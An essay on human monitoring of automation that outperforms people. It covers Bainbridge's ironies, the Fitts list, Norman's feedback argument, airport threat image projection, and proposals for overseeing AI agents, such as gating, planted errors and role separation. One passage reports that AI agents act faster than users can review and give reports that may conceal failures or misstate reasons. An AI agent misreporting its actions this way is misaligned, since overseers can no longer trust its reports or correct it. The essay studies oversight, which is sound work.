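# Leaving people only to monitor automation that outperforms them

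## How automation turns an operator into a monitor

Automation gives a machine a task that a person used to do, and the machine often does it better. An autopilot can hold an altitude more steadily than a pilot, and an automatic controller in a chemical plant can keep a temperature closer to its target than a worker turning a valve. These machines still fail now and then, so the companies that run them usually keep a person to watch them and step in when something goes wrong. Pilots, plant controllers, train signallers and drivers of partly automated cars all do some version of this job today. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have doubted since the early 1950s that people can do it well.

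### One operator, before and after

The change from operator to monitor is clearest in industrial control rooms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how the person at the controls there becomes a monitor of the automation.

An experienced operator who runs a process by hand can move its output to a new level quickly and smoothly with a few adjustments. A novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the output swings around the target. The experienced operator knows how large each adjustment should be and when to make it, and keeps that knowledge by using it.

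He also carries a mental picture of the plant, which consists of what he has already worked out from the meter readings about what the process is about to do and how he plans to respond. Building this picture takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*, which means knowing the current state of a process, what that state means and what is likely to happen next.

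Now the company installs an automatic controller, which makes the same adjustments faster and more consistently. The controller is a *superior automated subsystem*, an automated part of a larger system that does its task better on average than the operator would but still makes errors. The company keeps the operator, who remains responsible for the process. He no longer adjusts anything, but watches the displays and perhaps writes readings in a log. In this *monitor-only role*, the operator does none of the task, and his employer expects him only to notice failures and respond to them. He may respond by calling someone more senior or by a *takeover*, in which he resumes the task himself because the automation has failed or reached its limits.

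Monitoring is easier than controlling the process by hand until the operator has to take over. He has not made a large adjustment by hand for months, so he may make the process oscillate, as a novice would. He then has to wait to see what each action does before he tries the next. If a reading looks odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is at fault or he misjudged his last action. Correcting his own mistakes adds to his work. Something in the plant has probably also just failed, which calls for unusual actions. As Bainbridge pointed out, he needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at this moment, and he has neither. Researchers now use the term *out-of-the-loop problem* for cases where an operator takes over late or badly because he was not performing the task when the automation failed.

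Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. She thought monitoring was among the worst kinds of job because it is very boring and carries great responsibility, yet gives operators no chance to develop or maintain the skills they need. Monitoring also lowers a worker's status, inside the plant and outside it. She observed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring would insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the work no longer justified.

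### How designers decide who does what

Monitoring jobs like this are an unintended result of what engineers call function allocation, the step in which designers divide work between people and machines.

The best-known method for dividing work between people and machines is the Fitts list, eleven statements about what each does better. It comes from a 1951 report on the future of American air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and co-wrote. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list and defends it against six decades of criticism. A shortened version follows.

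| People did better in 1951 at | Machines did better in 1951 at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying large forces smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
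| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who takes the list literally automates every function that machines perform better and gives the rest to the operator. De Winter and Dodou think this captures the most important regularity in how automation spreads, which is that people automate what a machine does better than a person and have little reason to automate anything else. That seems right as a description of what engineers do, but it has well-known gaps as advice. The list compares person and machine one function at a time, and it leaves out boredom, motivation, training and the way one task keeps a person prepared for another. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list at all. Researchers have not dropped the list, and Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) returned to it in *Fitts' List Revisited*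 for a task that a person and a robot carry out together by physical contact.

The list also leaves out monitoring, a more important omission here. Before automation, nobody in the control room had to watch a controller for eight hours in case it failed. Automation created that task. A designer who divides the old functions between people and machines has no reason to ask who should do the new one, and it goes to the operator simply because he is there.

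Some critics argued that once an engineer can describe a task exactly, somebody can build a machine to do it, so a machine can replace any person who is comparable to it. De Winter and Dodou answer that the 1951 report credits people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, above all inductive reasoning. That answer is weaker now. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that no one had built a machine that reasons inductively, but de Winter and Dodou themselves note that machine learning has since put inductive reasoning into computers. So the left-hand column gets shorter over time, leaving fewer jobs that a literal reader would give to the operator.

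That process ends in *left-over allocation*, in which the designer automates whatever can be automated and gives the operator the rest. The European Union Agency for Railways' *New form of teamwork*, an article by the work psychologist Michèle Rieth, contrasts this with human-centred design, which starts from what the person needs to work well. Under that approach, automating a task is not always reasonable, even when it is efficient. The article's two cases show what left-over work is like for the operator.

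Air traffic controllers guide aircraft through a block of airspace. Part of their work was to decide the order in which approaching planes would land. A program called the Arrival Manager now proposes the order, taking account of flight paths, speeds and runway conditions. The controller has to check the proposal, which takes time, and then carry it out more or less passively. According to Rieth, some controllers resent this because working out the order was what attracted them to the job. The designers improved this one function without asking what it did for the person who performed it.

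The other case is the railway signaller. A system called automatic route setting reads the day's plan and sets the route for each train, usually first come, first served unless someone has entered other instructions. For safety reasons, engineers keep it separate from the system that manages delays, so it usually has no current delay data. When late trains get in each other's way, first come, first served can be the wrong rule. The signaller is left to resolve these conflicts, by switching the automation off at particular signals or editing the plan, and to take over when equipment malfunctions. If the automation lacks data, signals stay at stop and trains wait safely for him. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, and Rieth suggests this is one reason why air traffic control has not gone as far as the railways in letting machines carry out decisions.

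Engineers distinguish more levels of automation than "manual" and "automatic". *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, became known for its scale of ten levels. At the bottom, the person does everything. A few levels up, the computer suggests an action. Higher still, it acts if the person approves, or unless the person objects in time. At the top, it decides and acts alone, and tells the person only if it is set up to do so. The monitor-only role is in the upper part of the scale, where the machine acts without waiting for permission but the person can still intervene.

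A single scale does not show that a machine can take over some parts of a task and not others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Using this scheme, Rieth places air traffic control's automation mainly at the analysis stage, whereas automatic route setting also chooses actions and carries them out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also insisted that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it. The two schemes describe how much a machine does and at which stage, but a designer cannot use either to predict whether a person will do the remaining work well.

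### Bainbridge's argument

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, suffered a serious accident, and investigators named operator error among the causes. In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, the retired accident investigator Barry Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems, on the theory that this would remove human error too. Bainbridge was one of several researchers who explained why removing operators would not remove human error.

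In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and wants to remove him from the system. But designers also make errors, and these can be a major source of trouble in a running plant. (Bainbridge admitted that good figures were scarce, because people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were so difficult to interpret.) Automating the operator's task therefore replaces some operator errors with design errors, which may go unnoticed for years.

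A designer who automates a system because its operator is unreliable still leaves that operator the tasks that are too hard to automate. Bainbridge called these "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together. She thought designers often gave little thought to supporting the person who had to do them.

Monitoring and takeover are prominent in that collection. Takeover is difficult for an operator whose manual skills are out of practice and whose mental picture of the plant is out of date. Bainbridge argued that the problem remains even if the operator only watches and calls the supervisor when the controller misbehaves, because the supervisor is out of practice too, unless he has been keeping up his own skills. Bainbridge also argued that watching takes skill. In a batch process, where temperature and pressure have to follow a particular course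 over several hours, a reading that is correct at ten o'clock may be a sign of trouble at eleven. To notice a problem, the operator has to know what the readings should be at each moment, which takes special training or a special display.

Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. They can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge summed up this problem as the paradox that automating the process gives the operator a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do.

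People remember the paper mainly for its next point. The company installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, but now asks the operator to check that the controller is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this task impossible. Her short passage on it contains two claims that readers tend to confuse.

One claim is that if engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more factors and applying its criteria more exactly. An operator therefore can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

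The other claim concerns the operator's authority to overrule the computer. Suppose a company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task. If the operator thinks one of the computer's decisions is wrong, it is unclear why anyone should side with him, since the computer was supposed to improve on his judgement.

These claims hold under different conditions. Suppose a payroll computer works out ten thousand payslips in a second. The clerk who monitors it understands the arithmetic and could check any single payslip with a pencil. Her only problem is speed, and checking a sample without hurry the next morning would restore most of her usefulness. Now suppose a doctor has a whole afternoon to study one scan and thinks she sees a tumour, but a more accurate program has labelled the scan as healthy. The problem of authority still applies in full, because spending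 more time on the scan does not make her a better judge of it than the program.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program is right in 95 of 100 cases and the doctor in 85, that the answer is always yes or no, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 18 or 19 of the 100 cases, and the program will be right in roughly 14 of those and the doctor in roughly 4. If she overrules the program every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85. If she never overrules it, she adds nothing. To be of any use she has to tell the 4 cases from the 14, and Bainbridge asked, in effect, how she is supposed to do that.

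Bainbridge's claim about authority also applies only if people chose the computer because human judgement is inadequate. Companies also automate to cut costs or to spare people dull work, and in those cases the operator may judge as well as the machine or better. The railway signaller who knows about a delay that route setting has no data on is not a weaker judge of that particular conflict, however well the machine does on an ordinary day. Experiments can test whether a person who is worse on average can still pick out the machine's mistakes, but the answer remains in dispute.

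De Winter and Dodou think that Bainbridge and her successors have received credit for these ideas that belongs to Fitts. His 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. It noted that a controller can't decide sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time. It predicted that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot would lose some of his skill, and it recommended giving people active roles. It also described four possible arrangements for air traffic control: full automation, automation with a human monitor, partial automation with people performing the critical functions, and human control with good data and displays.

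This correction is fair, but it doesn't address all of Bainbridge's argument. The warnings that de Winter and Dodou quote from the report concern skill, alertness and knowledge of the traffic, so they would not apply to an ideal operator who was always practised and awake. Bainbridge's question about authority would still apply, because she asked what happens when the monitor is no longer the better judge. In 1951 he could still count as the better judge, since judgement was in the human column of the list.

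### Four separate difficulties

Later writers applying Bainbridge's work to machine learning have sorted the monitor's problems into four kinds: capacity, attention, attitude and keeping skills current. The division is useful because a measure that eases one kind of problem may not help with the others.

Capacity concerns what a human mind can follow. Suppose a supervisor in a trading firm watches a program that buys and sells shares in fractions of a second. By the time she has worked out why one trade looks odd, the program has made many more, possibly with the same fault. Being alert, suspicious and highly trained won't help her keep up. Bainbridge's claim about speed concerns capacity, as does her claim about authority, though there the person lacks good enough judgement rather than time.

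Monitoring requires a person to keep paying attention while almost nothing happens. A driver whose car steers and brakes by itself on a motorway may intend to watch the road, as the rules require, but find himself thinking about dinner after a long empty stretch. Psychologists use the term *vigilance decrement* for the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they watch for them. This can happen even to a driver who thoroughly distrusts the car.

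An operator's attitude to monitoring depends partly on trust in the automation. A ship's officer has seen the navigation system give the right position on every voyage for three years, so she stops comparing it with the radar. This is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. On another night she looks out of the window and sees a buoy where the system shows open water, but follows the system anyway. This is *automation bias*, which means following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. Bainbridge remarked only briefly that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, but much of the later research is about this problem.

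The last difficulty is the currency of skills, or whether the operator's abilities are still up to date. A pilot who lets the aircraft land itself every day will, after some years, land it less well by hand, an example Fitts and his co-authors used in 1951. The general term is *deskilling*, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because automation does the work that would exercise it. Never acquiring the ability may turn out to matter more, because a newcomer who has never flown by hand has no earlier skill to refresh through practice, as a rusty pilot does. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

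The four problems also make each other worse. Someone who cannot follow what a machine is doing can do little but assume it is right, so a lack of capacity encourages complacency. An operator who knows that his skills have faded has another reason to defer. But the problems need different remedies. A louder alarm may bring back the motorway driver's attention, but it doesn't help the trading supervisor. Regular manual landings keep a pilot in practice, but they don't help him judge whether to believe the instruments.

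### What else the person could do

In *human-computer collaboration*, an alternative to the monitor-only role, the operator keeps making some of the decisions during normal running, and the computer supports, checks or complements that work. For example, an air traffic controller might decide the landing order herself while a program warns her about conflicts she has missed. If she instead spent the day approving the program's order, she would be monitoring. A controller who collaborates is already working on the task when something goes wrong.

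People who accept most of Bainbridge's diagnosis still disagree about what to do. Some would keep the monitor and support the job with better alarms, better displays and regular practice. Bainbridge spent much of her paper on such measures. Others would leave the task to people until a machine can take it over completely, to avoid a period when the machine works well enough to make people less vigilant but still needs supervision. A third group would have person and computer share the work, which Bainbridge discussed in the last part of her paper. Advocates of sharing often hope for *complementarity*, in which the two together outperform either alone.

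Which of them is right depends largely on whether people notice the errors of a system that is usually right, whether someone who has only been watching can take over in time when it fails, and whether a less accurate person improves or worsens a more accurate machine's decisions. Whether a person should be there even if the answers to these factual questions are discouraging is only partly a factual question itself. Bainbridge expected people to remain, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human in them, a reason that does not depend on how well the human performs.

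## The case for keeping a monitor and supporting the job

Designers prepare automation for the conditions they can foresee, but it eventually encounters others. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) argued that people who run a complex system should always expect unexpected events, since only the type of event is a surprise. Until someone builds equipment that can handle every situation, a person has to be there for the situations it can't handle, even if it outperforms them at every routine task.

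The same argument applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction and are usually built on a language model. An agent might edit files, send messages or make payments. Developers deliberately make agents flexible, so no tester can list in advance everything an agent might do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

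A person who is less accurate than the program can also make the system safer by judging each case separately, so that disagreements can be checked. In the earlier invented example, the doctor's and the program's answers differ on 18 or 19 scans in 100, including about 4 of the program's 5 errors. Suppose the doctor reads every scan herself and the hospital sends all the disputed ones for a further test that settles the matter. Fewer than one error in 100 scans then gets through, instead of five, and she doesn't need to know which answer is wrong. This works only if her mistakes are different from the program's and the hospital has some way to settle disagreements. A faint tumour may be hard for both to detect, and many jobs have no further test.

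Supporters of keeping a human monitor also argue that when a monitor misses a fault that the instruments barely showed, the designer may be more to blame than the limits of human attention.

### Norman's argument about feedback

Norman, a cognitive scientist, took his evidence from aviation. In 1985 the outer right engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which would normally have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet in a vertical dive before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

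On a luckier flight, the second officer noticed that the fuel in one tank was dropping although he was feeding all three engines from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and he saw fuel pouring from it. Meanwhile the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. The autopilot had been turning it, in plain view of three people, to keep the unbalanced aircraft level.

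Norman then asked readers to imagine that the captain hands the aircraft to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain is just as much out of the loop, since someone else is flying. But a first officer who had to keep correcting to one side would probably mention it, and the crew would start looking for the reason. Norman concluded that the damage comes from a lack of continual feedback, and that automation causes it only because designers build it to work silently. They do so because the autopilot flies perfectly well without reporting what it is doing, so their task seems finished once it flies.

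Norman used his third case to show that a crew can lose track of what is happening even without automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low on Cape Cod, and the first officer said so. The captain did not answer, and the aircraft crashed. He was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack, but his silence was not unusual. He was the president of the airline, had just hired the first officer and hardly ever answered such calls. When captains at United Airlines pretended in a simulator to be subtly incapacitated, a quarter of the flights crashed. The Cape Cod case also weakens Norman's thought experiment a little, because human crewmates can be as uninformative as an autopilot.

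Norman's evidence consists of three incidents and an argument based on an imagined scenario, and he was still planning a formal experiment when he wrote. He also took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a 727 simulator. The second officer again missed the turned wheel, even though he had read the accident report. This was only one crew, but the result supports the claim that people do not necessarily notice information put in front of them.

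Norman wanted automation to talk like an experienced crew, frequently and informatively without being a nuisance. The first officer's imagined remark was useful because it was short and true. Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system, and existing attempts either gave too little information or commented too much. A language model can now produce a running commentary in plain English, but that has not solved the problem. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that generate plans, reasoning and actions faster than a user can review them, and whose reports may conceal failures or misstate the reasons for an action.

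### The supervisor as a manager

The engineer Thomas Sheridan, who co-developed the ten-level scale of automation, described the monitor's job more broadly. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines *supervisory control* as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The person works through a computer, much as a manager works through a knowledgeable member of staff.

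*Automation*, a short undated statement by Sheridan, divides supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. In a chemical plant, for example, the supervisor would decide what to produce that day, enter the targets and watch the run. If the pressure rose, he would work out why and step in, and he would change the settings for the next day. An operator who only monitors has lost much of this work.

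This description partly answers the complaint that a weaker judge cannot check a stronger one. Managers supervise people who are better than they are at particular tasks, and can still notice when a task no longer serves its purpose. The plant supervisor may not be able to hold a temperature as steadily as the controller, but may know that the customer has changed the order and the temperature is now wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy thought such systems could never be completely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set new subgoals.

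The comparison helps less when the machine pursues the right goal in the wrong way, because the supervisor then needs technical judgement again. Sheridan asserts that some combination of people and automatic machines is better than either alone, but he offers no data and concedes that the proper human role in each setting is still hard to work out. He also lists ways supervision can alienate people, including deskilling, misplaced trust and abandoning responsibility.

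### Making faults visible

Although Bainbridge was pessimistic about monitoring, she proposed practical help for operators who have to do it. She thought nobody could watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so she assigned this task to audible alarms and, if necessary, alarms on the alarms. In a large plant, the alarms also have to guide the operator to the right place. Many flashing red lights at once confuse the operator, so she also wanted software to analyse the alarms. Norman similarly complained about cockpits in which every instrument had its own fixed threshold and buzzer.

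A temperature alarm is no use if the controller keeps the temperature normal while something else deteriorates. For example, a heating system might open its valve a little further each hour because the boiler is failing. The room stays at 20 degrees until the valve is fully open, then gets cold quickly. A thermometer shows nothing wrong until then, but a display of the valve's position would have shown the trouble hours earlier. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to check for unusual movements in what they control, and to fail obviously. People who wrote about the Fitts list counted the gradual decline of human performance as an advantage, but she didn't want machines to copy it, because a gradual decline is hard for a monitor to spot.

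If an operator has to check individual decisions, Bainbridge wanted the computer to make them at a pace and by methods and criteria he can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a result can't trace the steps back to the point of disagreement. How much the lost efficiency matters depends on the work. A program that plans hospital treatment can probably wait ten minutes for a doctor, but a share-trading program that waited for its supervisor would lose most of its value. Checking also adds to the operator's work. Bainbridge mentioned a study in which performance got worse when a computer helped, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

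She also objected to her own suggestion that, in a batch process, a screen could show the operator the correct temperature at each moment. A computer that can calculate the correct temperature can also compare it with the actual one and sound the alarm, so the operator is unnecessary. He also won't watch a screen that almost never shows a fault.

The objection seems right for anything that can be calculated. Mitchell and colleagues likewise want automated checks for whatever needs no human judgement, so that people can save their attention for the rest. But a machine can't so easily check whether the calculation itself rests on a mistake. If the same broken sensor feeds both the controller and the alarm, the alarm stays silent. It is also impossible to write a check for a fault nobody has thought of. As Norman pointed out, any competent programmer could have written a check for the fuel leak,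 but the next anomaly would involve a different system. On this account, the person still has a role, but it is to catch the rarest faults without a list of what to look for.

### How much time the operator has

What a person can usefully do after an alarm depends on how fast the trouble develops, so Bainbridge's recommendations can be arranged by the time available.

| Situation | Recommended response |
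|---|---|
| Shutting the process down is simple and cheap | The automation shuts it down |
| The failure takes a few seconds and gives no warning | The automation responds, whatever the investment |
| The failure is somewhat slower | A practised operator gains time with rehearsed actions, and the automation carries out those he has no time for |
| The process can be left for several minutes | The operator works out what is happening and then acts |

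Even a well-supported monitor can't handle failures that take only seconds, and her example was a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. Someone who had been controlling the process by hand all morning would do no better than a monitor, because there would have been no earlier change to notice. If engineers can't build a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

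Operators need to stay in practice to handle slower failures, so Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that suggestion is laughable, she added, the company must provide a simulator. A crude simulator is good enough to teach how the process behaves, but operators need a realistic and expensive one to learn accurate fast reactions and to rehearse actions that gain time. Trainers can teach some fault-finding with still pictures of the control panel if the fault shows in a steady reading. If it shows only as a change over time, trainees need a simulator that displays the changing readings.

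Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge proposed teaching general strategies. For instance, trainees could be given faults that only the trainer knows about, so that they get used to reasoning from what they can see. She didn't think written procedures could replace this training, since procedures can't cover everything. She also found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

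The most successful automation may need the largest training budget, because operators who rarely have to intervene get almost none of the daily practice that frequent alarms would give them. A company that automated to save on labour may not welcome this expense. Bainbridge based her remedies on other people's studies and her own reasoning, and she did not report a trial of a plant that had adopted them all.

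### Proposals for people who oversee AI agents

Some of these remedies reappear in Mitchell and colleagues' inventory for AI agents. People who use an agent often also have to supervise it by approving its actions one after another, and they may soon stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper collects ideas from earlier research, and they did not test the whole set on overseers.

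The user could record his own decision before he sees the agent's. A manager choosing between three suppliers, for example, would write down her choice before opening the agent's recommendation. This keeps her from starting with the agent's answer and adjusting it slightly, and it leaves a record of disagreements. It also protects the independence that made the doctor useful in the invented example. In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that devices of this general kind, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance on AI advice in decision-making. But no one in the experiment supervised an agent through a long plan, and Mitchell and colleagues also cite it for early signs that users dislike such systems. A manager who records her own decision every time is also doing the task again, which is close to human-computer collaboration.

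Gating means that the agent waits for the user to explicitly verify a consequential step, such as deleting a database, before taking it. The agent may also have to offer several options instead of one to accept or reject. Mitchell and colleagues cite recent research on how people oversee agents, but give no result showing that gates catch errors. Gates in front of trivial steps would probably make things worse by tiring the user, so Mitchell and colleagues combine gating with a specification of what the agent may do without asking.

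Mitchell and colleagues would also rotate people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy studied in 1996 how moving tasks between person and machine affected the monitoring of automation, although that automation was not an AI agent. Regular unaided practice is much the same as Bainbridge's hands-on period. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for it on research on skill loss and don't report a trial of the exercises themselves.

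Separation of roles means that whoever approves the agent's work should not benefit from its approval. A programmer who has promised a feature by five o'clock has a reason to approve the agent's code at half past four, so a colleague without that deadline would review it instead. The idea is sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that tested it on overseers of agents. Like rotation and breaks, it has the advantage of not relying on tired people to notice that they are tired.

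Supporters of keeping a monitor agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that they would not make most of the organisational measures unnecessary. They point out that an explanation can be wrong, that users rarely study it closely, and that it can make them trust the system more than they should. A better screen also won't help someone who has been approving actions for six hours or who doesn't understand the work. This reply seems fair, though it does not show that the organisational measures would succeed where the tools fall short.

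### Planted errors at the airport

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. Airports have done something similar for many years, so this proposal has far more data behind it than most.

Airport security screeners examine X-ray images of bags but almost never see a bomb. *Threat image projection* shows them artificial threats by laying a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife over the image of a real passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the projected image disappears and he examines the bag again; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. If he fails to react in time, a message says he missed a projected image (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing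 individual screener performance*).

Airports use this method to make threats appear more often, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear, and to give screeners feedback to keep them motivated. Airports also judge screeners by their hit rate, the share of planted threats they detect. In the European Union, a screener whose hit rate is too low has to take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to theirs.

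In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether the hit rate deserves this much weight, using data on almost 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

Luck is one problem, because some screeners happen to get easier images than others. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences between them:

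reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

At 0.7, then, 30 per cent of the variation is error. Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by dividing each screener's results at random into two halves and measuring how well the halves agreed. They also confirmed that a standard formula describes how reliability grows with more images. If a set of images has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as large has

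*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. By the formula, a reliability of 0.9 would take nearly four times as many, or about 360. Over the whole period, the average requirement was 125 images for 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. Specialists in testing recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, so a screener's first few dozen images are too few to judge their performance.

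The requirement rose over the four years because hit rates rose. When nearly every screener finds nearly everything, the score no longer separates good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

A consistent score could still measure the wrong thing. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on planted threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the airport's security. Screeners passed 79 per cent of these tests on average. A screener one standard deviation better at detecting planted threats had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing (the ratio of successes to failures), which would raise a 79 per cent chance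 to about 85 per cent. Earlier evidence was mixed. In 2017, Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in a second.

Screeners did better on planted threat images than in covert tests, so a screener who finds 90 per cent of the planted images should not expect to find 90 per cent of real weapons. The images' artificial appearance may partly explain the difference. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, screeners judged that about a third of the images had visible flaws and looked unrealistic. A later study, *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), found flaws in only one image in six, with only a small effect on detection.

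Planted images test only a narrow part of the job. They don't show whether staff search a suspicious bag properly by hand or would find a knife under someone's coat. At this airport they also gave no false-alarm rate for individual screeners, so a screener who flagged every second bag could have had an excellent score. Buser and colleagues also warn that a screener who learns that an alarm was not due to a planted image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. The images can contain only threats that somebody thought to record, but the main reason for keeping a monitor is to deal with situations nobody anticipated.

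These screeners also did the searching themselves rather than monitoring a superior machine, because the X-ray equipment in the study had no automatic detection of explosives. The results support using planted targets to measure how well people find rare objects of a known kind. They don't show that planting targets makes people find more real ones, or that someone could use the same skill to catch mistakes in an agent's plan, which are less obvious than a gun in a suitcase.

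Researchers had often suggested keeping monitors alert by giving them more signals to detect. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. Threat image projection largely avoids this problem because the X-ray machine does not malfunction and the screener learns within moments which threats were artificial.

With an AI agent, the planted error would be in the agent's own output, which is closer to what Bainbridge warned against. Suppose an agent makes one real mistake in a thousand invoices and the company plants thirty more. An accountant who is never told which were planted will think the agent makes about thirty times as many mistakes as it does, and may start redoing its work. If the company reveals each planted error straight away, as airports do, she can ignore it when judging the agent. The company must also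 remove any planted errors she misses before anyone pays the invoices.

The monitor may also be wary of having her missed errors recorded. Mitchell and colleagues would use missed errors to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the same records to judge her performance. If her pay depends on those records, she has a strong incentive to learn what planted errors look like. The research Mitchell and colleagues cite for the claim that missed errors reveal a person's failing judgement comes from airports.

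## The case for human control until full automation is possible

Alarms, simulators and planted errors all leave the operator monitoring a machine. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose eliminating that role. Under their *cliff-edge principle*, designers wait until automation can do a task without a human backup, then automate the whole task in one step. Until then, a person does the work and technology only assists.

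The name comes from Young and Stanton's graph of the driver's share of the work. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car drives itself wherever a person could. Manufacturers tend to introduce each level as soon as they can build it, so the driver's share falls in steps. On Young and Stanton's graph, it stays at its maximum until level 5 is ready, then drops straight to zero.

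Under partial automation, the driver becomes a monitor and gets out of practice, as Bainbridge's operators did. Young and Stanton, drawing on a 1987 paper by the psychologist James Reason, add that the machine helps most when the task is easy and least when it is hard. Making the machine more reliable doesn't solve the problem until it is completely reliable, because people depend more on a system that fails less often. Norman, who wanted to give monitors better feedback, was also the source of Young and Stanton's rule that designers should either improve automation or remove it.

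Young and Stanton make an exception for narrow functions that need either little conscious thought or a response beyond human ability, as long as the automation keeps to its own small task. Electronic stability control, for example, corrects a skid faster than a driver could, while the driver goes on steering. Some fast jets are impossible to fly without a computer. Young and Stanton add that such systems already follow the cliff-edge principle, because nobody has to supervise them.

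That leaves designers some room for argument, since almost any function looks complete if you define it narrowly enough. Adaptive cruise control, for example, does the whole job of keeping a set distance from the car in front. Young and Stanton would still rather use its sensors to tell drivers how quickly they are closing on that car, and leave the pedals to them. They even ask whether more visible brake lights would be enough.

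Young and Stanton reviewed earlier research and found wide support for the idea among their colleagues, but they ran no experiment comparing a direct switch from manual control to full automation with a gradual one. They also concede that keeping someone in manual control for very long periods, as on a long-haul flight, is debatable. A pilot who has flown by hand for ten hours may know what the aircraft is doing but be too tired to land it well.

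### How reliable is reliable enough?

The paper that sorts the monitor's difficulties into capacity, attention, attitude and currency of skills makes a related argument. It argues that probably nothing can stop people becoming complacent about a machine that is nearly always right, so it looks for ways to avoid having anyone monitor such a machine when the stakes are high.

They suggest three options. A designer can use a tool with such obvious faults that nobody will trust it blindly. For example, a judge who knows that a program often wrongly predicts which prisoners will reoffend still has to study the case, but its predictions may reflect patterns in thousands of other cases that she couldn't have seen. The designer can also divide the task and automate only some parts. Or the designer can wait until the machine is very reliable before anyone uses it.

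The developer of a visibly imperfect tool will probably improve it, and the same writers worry that complacency will then return unnoticed. Dividing the task has a similar weakness, because any automated part that is reliable, but not enough to be left unchecked, still needs a monitor. Both options therefore depend on knowing how reliable a machine must be before people can safely stop checking it.

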